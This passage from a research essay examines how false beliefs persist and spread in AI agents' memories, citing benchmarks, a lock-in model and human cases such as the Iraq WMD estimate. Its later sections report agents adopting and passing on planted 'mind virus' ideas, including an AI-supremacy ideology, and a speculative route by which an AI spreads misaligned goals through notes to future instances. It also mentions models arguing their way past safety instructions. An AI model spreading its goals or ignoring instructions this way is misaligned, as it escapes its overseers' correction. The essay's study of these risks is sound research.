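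An agent that can't edit its memory also can't withdraw a false note. But the principle concerns records of events, so a developer could protect the raw records and still let the agent revise the conclusions it drew from them. Anthropic's memory tool lets the model update or delete any file in its directory, without distinguishing records from conclusions.

### Notes that help themselves to last

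A claim may also persist in memory for reasons unrelated to its truth or to anyone's goals. The argument for this has the same form as natural selection:

1. Stored entries differ in how much their own content or wording raises the chance that the agent will store and retrieve them.
2. The agent can keep or read only some of its entries, so those with an advantage last longer or come up more often.
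3. When the agent rewrites its memory, the new entries tend to retain whatever gave the old ones their advantage.
4. Entries with an advantage therefore make up a growing share of what the agent reads, and nobody has to intend this.

A small advantage can be enough. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 notes have one. Each time the agent condenses its memory, these notes have a 90% chance of surviving and the others a 70% chance. The odds that a surviving note is one with the advantage then change with every round:

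new odds = old odds × (0.9 / 0.7)

Notes with the advantage start as 10% of the total, or odds of 1 to 9. Their share rises to 28% after five rounds and 58% after ten, although no note has copied itself. The number of notes with the advantage has fallen from ten to three or four, but only two or three of the other 90 are left.

The first premise has reasonable support. Wording can affect storage. In Kwon's test of Zep, the product stored rumours as facts but not claims marked "probably". Content can matter too. Each drawing that one island agent added to its list gave it more to read and extend next time. Similarly, an agent that reads a note saying a service is broken is less likely to make the calls that would disprove it.

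Whether the second premise holds depends on the software. The island agents kept nearly every note, so the notes competed only if an agent read some and not others. Software that does delete entries often removes those that led to poor results, which works against false notes that have an advantage. But Xiong and colleagues found that this protection can fail when a language model judges the results.

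The third premise is the least certain. The logs that Wang and colleagues studied are consistent with it, but don't establish that new rules repeat the mistakes of old ones, as inheritance would require.

If the first three premises hold, entries can persist without anyone intending it. The hot stove effect shows how a false belief can last because of the behaviour it causes. But this doesn't show that the system benefits. The entry "The service is broken" may persist even though it wastes the agent's time in every session. To conclude that the system's beliefs will come to serve the system, we would need the further premise that entries which favour the system are more likely to last.

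Accumulated beliefs could come to serve the system itself if an agent decides what to save by judging its own work. If it rates failed work too highly, it will too readily record its methods as successful, and later sessions will reuse them. The bias would come from the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, and its effects would build up in memory. This argument combines results from separate studies, none of which followed an agent through the whole process.

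### Rewarding bad advice

Users can also influence what an assistant's memory reinforces. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that suggests caffeine for a headache, and the user thanks it. The assistant saves this as a success, collects similar stories, and eventually recommends far too much coffee.

To test this process, the researchers gave nine models a memory that mixed sound entries with misleading ones. The misleading entries were mostly accurate but left out a warning or generalised too far. Each case had three related tasks in a row, and the software added the model's response to memory after each one. In one condition, another language model played a biased user who praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution. The benchmark had 108 cases where the model gave advice on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 where it carried out a task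 with tools.

The table shows the average share of responses that a judge, GPT-5.2, classed as unsafe. The averages come from the paper's results for individual models, because two of the overall averages in its text don't match those results.

| Task and feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
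| Tool use, no feedback | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Tool use, biased feedback | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

The advice got worse as the models' responses accumulated with biased feedback, but not when there was no feedback. By the third round, the share of unsafe responses was about ten percentage points higher with biased feedback than with none. The difference for tool use was about six points.

The increase in tool-use failures without feedback probably has little to do with memory. Xie and colleagues ran two of the models on these tasks without memory, and their failure rates rose just as much (from 78.3% to 89.2% for Qwen3-32B, for example). The later tasks must have been harder. But memory made a large difference in the advice cases. In the third round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice in 55% of cases with the contaminated memory and 21.2% with no memory.

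These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers planted the misleading entries before the first round and the judge counted a response as unsafe even if its only fault was not mentioning the relevant risk. The benchmark is also only a partial test of the selection argument. The software kept every response, so no entry displaced another, and three rounds leave little time for differences to build up. The results do show that praise stored next to a response can push later responses in the same direction. Here the user's preferences, not the system's interests, determined that direction.

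Letting a model correct its memory helped, but less so when feedback was biased. In the third round of advice cases with biased feedback, giving Gemini a correction tool and web search reduced its unsafe responses from 80% to 30%. It is unclear how much of this reduction came from the search results. Most models became worse at identifying misleading memory entries from one round to the next.

### Echoes of human motives

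Herd himself gives a reason to expect less self-serving error from language models than from people. He argues that people reason towards convenient conclusions partly because of feelings such as pride, shame and competitiveness. A language model has no direct equivalent, but it learned from text by people who have these feelings, so it may carry weaker "echoes" of their habits of thought. Training on human approval adds a different bias, towards what its raters wanted to hear. Herd expects this to make models inaccurate but not misaligned, though he says he is unsure.

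The experiments partly support him. If something like pride made models lenient, telling them they had written the code should have raised their ratings, but it hardly did. Howe and Carroll's models also favoured whatever their training had rewarded, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a model stood to gain from recommending a risky option over a safe one.

But the distinction between inaccurate and misaligned is only partly reassuring, because those same models used their arguments to disregard explicit instructions, including instructions about safety. If an agent stores such an argument and acts on it for months, it can harm people even if it has no interests of its own.

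### Telling self-favouring errors from random ones

An agent whose errors are random should underrate its work about as often as it overrates it. But errors that consistently lean one way don't necessarily favour the system. Avoiding a tool, for example, mostly preserves false beliefs that the tool is broken, and these make an agent do worse.

A better test is to change only what the errors are thought to favour and see whether the errors change accordingly. For self-assessment, researchers can show a model the same action once as its own and once as someone else's, or compare its ranking of an answer with those of outside judges. For reward, they can train identical models towards opposite behaviours. Researchers have found errors that change in this way in both kinds of experiment, at least in some models.

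Researchers could plant pairs of false notes in an agent's memory, with both notes equally plausible and equally relevant to its tasks. One note in each pair would lead the agent to consult it again or to avoid evidence against it, and the other would not. If the selection argument is right, the first kind will survive more often, and rewritten versions will keep the feature that helped it survive. Other pairs should consist of true notes, to check whether the advantage is independent of accuracy. The researchers would also need to record every note that disappeared, because the memory itself would contain only the survivors.

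A further comparison would test whether the surviving notes serve the system. Half of the planted notes could overstate the agent's past success and half could understate it by the same amount. If both kinds lasted equally well, errors would persist without favouring the agent. If the overstatements lasted longer, the researchers could repeat the test with a fresh copy of the model deciding what to save. The bias should then shrink if it came from the agent judging its own work.

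## Do agents that share a memory correct errors or spread them?

An agent that works alone can check its notes only against its own experience, but agents that share a memory can also check them against one another's notes. One of the island agents believed it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them. If it could have read the other twelve agents' notes, it might have found one that described stacking blocks that way, which would have given it a reason to test its belief.

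Suppose several agents each call the conversion service once, at different times. The service works but times out on 30% of calls, and any agent that gets a timeout notes that the service is broken. With one agent, the memory has a 30% chance of being wrong. With five agents, the chance that most of the notes are wrong falls to 16%, and with fifteen it falls to 5%.

This works only if the agents' errors are independent, meaning one agent's mistake doesn't make the same mistake more likely in another. If all fifteen agents call during the same overload, or if fourteen of them copy the first agent's note, the chance that most are wrong returns to 30%. A reader may also count the fifteen matching notes as separate evidence.

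Errors can also be partly dependent. A standard formula gives the number of independent estimates that n correlated ones are worth when someone averages them:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two agents. If ρ is 0.44, nine agents are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise that number above 2.3.

Copies of one model often make the same mistakes because they learned them in training. Several copies of Gemini playing Pokémon Blue might all have gone looking for the TEA, an item that isn't in that game. Agents that share a memory have a further problem because each bases its next note on the same text. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that points both ways. Becker and colleagues found that majorities can correct misinformed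 agents, while Kohli found that panels of model judges tend to err together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends always using a different model to monitor other agents, ideally one from a different family. That should reduce the errors they share from training, but two unrelated models can still believe the same false document.

### Deciding what a shared memory admits

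Li and colleagues tested whether rules for admitting claims to a shared memory can keep falsehoods out. In each run, six agents worked for six rounds on invented material. Each agent read its own sources and the shared memory, then proposed claims. A rule decided whether to admit each claim, ask for more evidence, keep it private or abstain. Every agent could read admitted claims from the next round on. At the end, a separate model answered a question using only the memory.

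The researchers ran 100 such set-ups with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the four. It reports false answers as a share of all set-ups, and correct answers as a share of the set-ups that contained a true answer.

| Rule | Admits a claim if | False claims admitted | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
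| Share everything | always | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 11–100% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Consistency check | it fits its cited sources and related memories | 82–100% | 33–48% | 62–67% |
| Model as judge | a language model approves it | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independence vote | two sources support it, after near-duplicates are merged | 12–31% | 11–18% | 17% |
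| Source authority | a recent official source supports it and nothing contradicts it | 12–16% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The "majority vote" rule is a weak test of agreement because it accepts a claim with only one supporting source if it detects no contradiction. With Llama agents, the rule rejected 89% of false claims, but the final model still gave a false answer in 45% of set-ups, because the agents kept restating the same falsehoods and one accepted copy was enough to mislead it.

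The independence vote comes closer to meeting what pooling requires. It identified copies by their wording, so it rejected every word-for-word copy of a false source. When the second source reworded the first, the vote counted them as two sources, and the final model gave the false answer in 68% of cases. The vote also admitted only 5–13% of true claims, a smaller share than of false ones, because it rejects true claims that have only one source.

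The consistency check, taken from a published defence called A-MemGuard, let falsehoods through because each came with a source that supported it. With Claude's agents, the check held back about a third of the true claims and none of the false ones.

Source authority did best overall, but it relied on how each copy was labelled. It rejected reworded copies labelled as web text, but when the researchers labelled the same kind of copy as an official register document, the final model's false answers rose from 0% to 70%.

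Even a rule based on perfect information about which sources were copies could not establish whether independent sources were right. It admitted a falsehood in 95% of cases when a second source restated it independently. Independent sources are less likely to share a mistake by chance, but the researchers had written this mistake into both.

Merging duplicates after admission didn't help much either. When Llama agents used Mem0 as their store, it merged 86% of admitted claims into existing memories, but the store still ended up with a false belief in 60% of set-ups, compared with 63% without Mem0.

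The best evidence for correction comes from how the final model handled disagreement in the memory. When the memory held one false belief and no true one, the model repeated the falsehood in 98% of 553 tests. It gave only the false answer in 15% of the 160 tests where the memory also held a true belief, and gave both answers in another 29%. Recording the disagreement therefore reduced false answers, but less so as false entries accumulated. With three or more false beliefs against one true one, the model gave the false answer in 42% of tests, though there were only 24 of these. The protection may also depend on the test design, because every test with both beliefs came from a scenario in which an authoritative confirmation of the truth arrived later.

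Falsehoods entered the shared memory even when agents could not repeat each other. Li and colleagues reran 60 of the set-ups with two of the models, admitting every claim and letting the agents write to the memory but not read it. Claude's agents then made 2.2 claims per set-up, down from 8.3, so most of their earlier claims had come after reading the memory. The number of false claims admitted barely changed for Claude, from 28 to 27, and stayed at 33 for Qwen. The falsehoods had come from the original sources, and reading the memory had mainly led agents to agree with what was already there. That agreement could do more damage under a rule that admits claims based on how many agents support them, but the researchers didn't test this. None of their rules withdrew a claim once it was admitted, so the benchmark measures how well a group keeps errors out but provides little evidence about whether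 it could remove them later.

### One liar and five honest agents

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* studies deliberate persuasion, which was absent from the previous benchmark even though its feeds were false by design. One of six agents promotes a fabricated claim, such as that a real pop group has a new member. The agents exchange messages, keep private memories and search a small simulated web. The fabricator publishes a supporting article every round, and so does any honest agent that has accepted the claim. The researchers liken the result to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

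The researchers tested ten models on 540 claims. When asked directly, the models accepted between 0% and 9% of them. After ten rounds together, the honest agents' acceptance averaged 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B did worse than the smaller Qwen models.

Accepting some of these claims is reasonable. A model can't know every line-up change, and no other page on the simulated web mentioned the invented person or product, so nothing there contradicted the article. These reasons don't justify accepting claims that violated a mathematical definition or a physical law, which the Qwen models did 82% of the time.

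Most of the effect came from the shared web. Qwen3-8B's agents accepted 85% of claims with web search alone, 27.5% with conversation alone, and 6.6% with private memory alone, the last not much more than when asked directly. Repetition was not necessary, since one fabricated article among ten search results was enough for 88% acceptance in a separate test where agents did not interact.

In another experiment, the fabricator stopped after five rounds. Five rounds later, acceptance of its claims had moved by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, in both models tested. The fabricator's articles were still online and nothing had refuted them, so a fresh agent would probably have accepted the claims too. The result is therefore consistent with capture but not clear evidence of it.

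The tests of remedies provide more evidence about correction. They used only Qwen3-8B, and the two corrections began in round 6, after the fabricator had left.

| Remedy | Honest agents accepting the claim | Claims that all five accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official" label on the original web pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
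| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| A correction sent to every honest agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The official label could hardly have helped, because the labelled pages contained nothing about the invented claims. The refutations contained contrary evidence, but agents had to find it among the search results. The direct correction reached every agent and worked much better, although more than a quarter still held to the claim. These agents are the most likely examples of capture in the study, but confirming this would require a comparison with fresh agents given the same correction.

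### Ideas that get agents to pass them on

The Mandela-effect study cites *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), which defines a mind virus as a claim or goal that leads agents who adopt it to pass it on to others. The researchers had a language model write many versions of each one, kept the versions that spread best, and had the model revise those.

Researchers tested how well ideas spread among agents in two settings. In one, six coding agents shared a project, and the researchers gave one agent an idea and told that agent to spread it. In the other, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales. Models also differed widely. In the coding setting, Gemini 3 Flash adopted an ideology of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6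 and GPT-5.4 did not.

How often agents passed an idea on depended heavily on where they stored it. Some agents had a file that the software copied into their standing instructions at the start of every session, which put its contents in their operative context rather than only in stored memory. In tests of ideas that called for a specific action, agents that stored the idea there passed it on in 55% of later meetings. Agents that stored it in an ordinary file did so in 17%, mostly because they never brought it up.

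If an agent passes an idea on with probability p at each meeting, the idea will tend to spread exponentially once each agent that holds it meets more than 1/p others. If p is 55%, two meetings per agent would be enough, provided p stays the same from one agent to the next.

The content often changed as it spread. In one chain, a message arguing for AI rights lost its position on rights but kept the invitation to treat the next agent as real and ask it to do the same. Some of these diluted ideas spread as well as before. This somewhat supports the view that entries can last for reasons unrelated to their truth, and here the feature that helped them last passed from copy to copy. But the researchers had selected ideas that spread well, so the experiment doesn't show that such ideas arise on their own.

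A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them. Some warned agents even persuaded a partner that had adopted one to remove it from its files, so corrections can also spread between agents. A general reminder did far less against the fabricated claims in the Mandela-effect study, perhaps because a false fact is harder to recognise as suspicious than a request to copy text into one's own instructions.

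The same method also failed to produce an idea that spread through a simulated social network by posts alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that ideas had spread very successfully on Moltbook, a real network for AI agents. They call the risk real but currently limited.

Their experiments deliberately introduced the motive to spread, but Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes how a value could itself provide that motive. An agent that wants to influence the long-term future has a reason to make later instances want the same thing, whereas an agent that learns a service is broken has no such reason to spread that belief. A shared long-term memory lets the first agent pass on its goal. Redwood gives the example of an AI that, in a few contexts, objects to how its developer treats AI systems and leaves a prominent note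 for future instances. A value that was rare at first could become common in this way, while equally rare values without that motive would fade. Redwood calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear example of it happening.

### The loop between models and their users

People and chatbots can form a similar group, with the model holding the shared memory. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, people adopt some of the models' claims, and later models are trained on what those people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop can entrench false beliefs in a whole population, because users treat the model as an independent source when it is partly repeating their own views.

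Their mathematical version has one model and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone keeps making noisy but unbiased measurements, and each round everyone also updates on what they heard in the round before:

user's confidence = own evidence + λ₂ × model's confidence

model's confidence = own evidence + λ₁ × sum of the users' confidence

Confidence here means precision, the inverse of the variance. The model gives each user's view a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's view a weight of λ₂. Neither the model nor the users subtract the part of the other's view that originally came from them.

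A piece of old evidence therefore goes from the users to the model and back, and each round trip multiplies its weight by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The population locks in if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, each round trip cuts the weight of old evidence to a quarter, so new measurements eventually outweigh it and everyone converges on the truth. With both weights at 0.2, each round trip quadruples the weight of old evidence. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, too slowly to outweigh the early errors, and the probability of converging on the true value is zero. The threshold for 100 users is a weight of only 0.1 on each side.

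The result doesn't determine how large the final error will be. It also assumes fixed weights, whereas people may trust a source less once they notice that it repeats them. Qiu and colleagues point out that fact-checking works against the error. But their general theorem isn't specific to people, so it would apply equally to AI agents that mistake their shared memory for an independent source.

In a simulation covering four disputed topics, 100 agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano stated their views, and another copy of the model summarised these views and presented the summary as an expert opinion. On every topic, the group converged on a position near one end of the scale. The agents received no outside evidence, so the simulation did not test whether they would resist correction.

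Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree, and measured diversity as the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time, and it should start to fall faster when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one.

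In Qiu and colleagues' data, the trend in conceptual diversity turned downward at all three version changes they could examine. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden turn on the date of an update suggests that the update contributed. When they followed individual heavy users and controlled for other factors, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They measured the range of concepts in people's messages, which doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs were false or hard to change.

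Over the whole year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users on three of the six measures, including the main one. The diversity of all concepts taken together fell among GPT-3.5-turbo users. Part of the difference between the models might arise because people took demanding, specialised work to one and the rest to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap on moral and political subjects. They suggest that some users were learning to use the model for more things, which would widen the range of ideas they brought to it. They leave open how this interacts with the feedback loop.

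## What do human and institutional cases teach?

Most experiments on AI agents are recent and small. People and institutions have a much longer record of holding on to unsupported beliefs, and psychologists, lawyers and official inquiries have documented some cases in detail. These cases suggest mechanisms to look for in AI systems and remedies to try, but they cannot show that AI systems fail for the same reasons.

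### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested whether people keep a belief after learning that its only evidence was invented. Their participants, 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, tried an unfamiliar task that required telling things apart. The researchers told some that they had succeeded and others that they had failed, regardless of their actual performance, and then explained that they had fixed these results in advance. Participants still judged their own ability partly by the false results.

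In the second experiment, observers who watched the task and overheard the explanation also kept their first impression of the participant's ability. They had little pride at stake, so pride can't fully account for the effect. That makes the result more relevant to language models.

People may also think up reasons for what they have been told, and they can keep believing those reasons after the evidence is discredited. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two case studies suggesting that taking risks makes someone either a better or a worse firefighter. Some participants wrote an explanation of the link. People still tended to believe in the link after learning that the case studies were fictitious, and explaining it seemed to help the belief persist.

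The report-writing agent could do something similar. Having noted that the conversion service is broken, it might add the explanation that the service can't handle large files. If an engineer later deletes the first note, the second still gives the agent a reason to avoid the service. The engineer can also search the agent's memory for such explanations and delete them, as the researchers did with one island agent's false note about stacking blocks, but nobody can do this with a person's memory.

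People may go on reasoning from a claim even after they accept and remember its correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire, but they did so less when the correction came with another possible cause, such as arson. A retraction alone leaves a gap in the explanation, which the withdrawn claim still fills. By analogy, replacing the agent's false note with "the server was overloaded that day and works now" might work better than just deleting it, though this would need testing on agents. Unlike these readers, a model with both the claim and the correction in its context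 window rereads them together each time and doesn't have to recall either.

People can also remember a claim but forget where it came from. In 1989, Larry Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of names they knew were not famous. A day later, they were more likely to call these names famous than to call other unknown names famous, apparently because the names felt familiar and they had forgotten the list. Memory software has a similar effect when it saves a remark without its speaker and setting, but it does this in one step and leaves a record that an engineer can inspect. Restoring the source may not be enough for a model, since most of Kwon's agents gave it little weight.

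### Regulators who come to agree with an industry

The word "capture" comes from the study of regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want, partly because a few firms with a lot at stake can organise more easily than a large public whose members each have little at stake. In this traditional theory, regulators favour the industry for material reasons such as bribes, budgets or the prospect of a well-paid job.

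*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes regulators who favour an industry because they have come to see the world as it does. In one example, Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. While the case was under way, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. This meant Citibank had to follow only the law of South Dakota, where its credit card business was based. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. The rule helped the banks, but the regulator may have sincerely believed that sparing them from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper.

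Kwak identifies three influences that can shape such beliefs without bribery. Regulators tend to trust people they see as part of their own group, people of high status, and people they know socially. He supports each with experiments from other settings. Swiss officers in training, for example, trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than others. In another experiment, players offered more money to people who had been labelled "stars", effectively at random, after a trivia quiz.

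Kwak expects these influences to matter most when the evidence is complex and hard to judge, because people then rely on who is making an argument. Industry also has more chances to make its case. Early in 2011, the head of the agency that regulates derivatives estimated that over 90% of its 475 recent meetings had been with larger institutions or corporations. When staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a bank in 2010, a bank executive mistook one of the bank's own government regulators for one of the visitors, and the regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you."

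The closest counterpart in AI is a model that oversees other agents. If it receives only their summaries, it depends on them for information, as some regulators depend on the firms they supervise. The second instance of Gemini that reviewed the Pokémon game had a similar problem.

The comparison between people and models is weaker for the causes of capture. A human reviewer may have former colleagues in the business under review or hope for a job there, but a model has neither motive. Models do sometimes favour their own answers, but familiar wording may explain this better than loyalty to a group.

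Kwak's cultural capture resembles epistemic capture in that the belief may resist both incentives and rational argument. A regulator who sides with an industry for money would switch sides for a better offer, but one who has absorbed the industry's outlook might not. Kwak concedes that cultural capture is usually impossible to prove, because a regulator's belief always has several possible explanations and nobody can rerun a career without the influence. With an AI system, researchers can do almost exactly this by comparing it with a fresh copy that lacks the accumulated context.

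### Judgments built on earlier judgments

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for policymakers, that Iraq had biological weapons, was making chemical weapons again and had restarted its nuclear programme. After the invasion in 2003, investigators found no evidence of a restarted nuclear programme and no substantial stocks of chemical or biological weapons. A Senate committee examined the failure in 2004, and a presidential commission did so in 2005.

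The WMD Commission's *Case Study* did not fault analysts for initially suspecting Iraq. Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors, and after the 1991 Gulf War the agencies had discovered that its nuclear programme was much more advanced than they had thought. But over time this reasonable hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. A review published by the CIA also found that the analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and on old, untested assumptions.

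The commission called it "layering" when analysts built one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. For example, the estimate stated that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the previous year. Analysts based this on satellite images of activity at ammunition depots, which they took to be the movement of chemical weapons. A later reassessment concluded that the activity had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

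Some invented numbers show how much certainty can disappear in such a chain. Suppose analysts are 80% sure that the activity involves chemical weapons. If it does, they are 80% sure that Iraq is supplying the weapons to its forces, and if that is true, 80% sure that it has recently made more. The chance that all three judgments are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

A reader who sees only the last judgment in a chain, marked as 80% likely, will be much too confident in it. The same thing happens to an agent that reads a summary of summaries that no longer includes the original hedges.

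Layering also linked judgments about different weapons programmes. One senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little in the way of a chemical weapons programme. They moved away from that view when a source code-named Curveball described mobile laboratories for biological weapons, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Curveball had made his story up, so confidence that both programmes existed rested partly on a fabrication.

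Repetition made weak evidence look stronger. The President received short intelligence articles each morning, and a run of them on one subject seemed to offer fresh confirmation even when they all came from the same source. Analysts had a similar problem with the CIA's raw reports, which often didn't show whether they came from one source or several. Careful, highly trained people double-counted evidence because they lacked the information to avoid it.

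Analysts often treated evidence against the presumption as support for it. Most agencies believed that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and analysts called this a cover story. But Iraq would probably have said this whether or not it was true, so under Bayes' rule the statement should have barely changed the odds. The tubes themselves were better evidence, because they had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

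The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated another false report, from a man it later identified as a fabricator, and never recalled it. His information appeared in the 2002 estimate and then in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, which Powell gave almost a year after the source had been officially discredited. An AI memory has the same weakness when summaries and rules remain after the entry they were based on is gone.

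Two differences limit the comparison. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so analysts had some reason to suspect deception when they found nothing. A file-conversion service has no such history, so an agent has much less reason to treat a successful conversion as misleading. Getting new evidence from inside Iraq was also dangerous and difficult, whereas the report-writing agent can test its belief with a single call.

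### How citation turned a hypothesis into fact

Scientists usually cite sources for their claims, but this doesn't always prevent the same problem. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one biomedical claim through the literature. The claim was that muscle fibres in the disease inclusion body myositis produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages them. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

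He then used a method similar to a search engine's to find the ten papers with the most authority in this network. Six of them contained no data on whether the claim was true. The other four all came from one laboratory, and two of these probably reported mostly the same data.

Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, reported on 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, out of the thousands in a typical sample. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to papers with original data, and the six critical papers received 6%. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, which suggests that researchers neglected them because of their findings and not because of who wrote them.

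Researchers didn't mention the critical data, though nobody had published a rebuttal of them, and review articles repeated the claim to new readers. By 2007, the network had 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones. Greenberg suggests that negative results spread poorly because the researchers who report them have little more to say about them. Something similar could happen in an agent's memory, since an agent is more likely to write a note about a failed call than about a conversion that works as expected.

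Some statements also became firmer as researchers cited them. One paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come first. Of the 37 citations used to support this idea about timing, nine led to papers that didn't discuss timing. Another study found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as support for the claim.

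An agent's memory could develop the same faults if its notes refer to one another. The agent might cite an earlier note for a stronger claim than the note contains, or cite one that doesn't address the point. But scientists choose what to cite partly to persuade readers and win grants, and Greenberg found distorted citations in eight of the nine funded grant proposals he could examine. An agent that writes notes for its own later use has no such audience, so its errors are more likely to come from careless summarising.

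Greenberg studied only one claim and chose it himself, so his paper doesn't show how common the pattern is. He also examined how researchers supported the claim, not whether it was true.

### Which remedies worked

The best evidence for a remedy comes from small experiments on individuals. Ross and colleagues found that telling participants their results were fake was not enough to remove their false views of their own ability. Also explaining how a first impression can survive the loss of its evidence generally was. Kwak cites another experiment, in which people played opposing sides in a lawsuit. Making them list the weaknesses of their own case removed their bias in their own favour and made a settlement easier to reach.

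Institutions have adopted more elaborate remedies, with less evidence that they work. By the time the WMD Commission reported, the CIA had introduced fuller descriptions of its sources, which should help analysts tell corroboration from repetition. The military's human intelligence service had taken steps to recall fabricated reports, and officials were working on a standard to link each recalled report electronically to its withdrawal notice. The people who gather intelligence would also help prepare national estimates from the start. The commission welcomed these changes but said it was too early to tell whether the new procedures for estimates would work.

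The commission's account suggests that warnings and dissent do not always correct a settled belief. CIA analysts received information that Curveball might be unreliable but continued to believe him. The 2002 estimate included dissents from the State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force that were at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority view, but the majority view remained the official judgment. Caveats could also appear too late to have much effect. The agencies acknowledged only on page 13 of the estimate that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War, after twice stating that Iraq was rebuilding it. The commission encouraged the use of groups whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, but called them an incomplete solution. It wanted analysts to consider other explanations for each piece of evidence as it arrived, before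 they had formed a conclusion.

For financial regulation, Kwak suggests longer bans on lobbying by former regulators, official advocates for consumers, outside review of an agency's analysis, and "devil's advocates" within agencies. In 2010, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the first federal agency whose main task was protecting consumers of financial products. But Kwak expects cultural capture to keep favouring the banks. He also notes that the close contact that causes it can help regulators get useful information, which they could lose if that contact ended. Outside criticism doesn't always work either. In 2005, the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that the financial system was becoming less stable. Senior figures criticised him strongly, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy.

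Greenberg tested a remedy only in a computer simulation, altering the citation network so that every paper supporting the claim also cited the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked as authorities. He infers that belief in the claim would have been balanced if researchers had cited fairly. The simulation shows that selective citation was enough to produce the one-sided ranking, but a paper's place in a network only indirectly reflects what scientists believe, since readers might have seen the critical papers and still dismissed them.

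### Limits of the comparison

An AI system is easier to study than a person or a government agency because researchers can copy, inspect and reset it. The intelligence agencies, by contrast, couldn't forget what they had believed about Iraq before reviewing the evidence again. With an AI agent, researchers could test a remedy in days, even if it hasn't been tested in an institution.

The three departments that dissented over Iraq had their own experts and habits of analysis. Copies of one model are less useful as critics than such departments because they share the model's training.

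Most language models probably have no pride, career or reputation to protect, but the experiment with observers suggests this may help less than one would hope.

People can also check a belief against the world in ways that many AI systems can't. Inspectors searched sites in Iraq, and pathologists looked at muscle samples under a microscope. An agent that works only with text depends on what people and programs have written, including the text its tools return.

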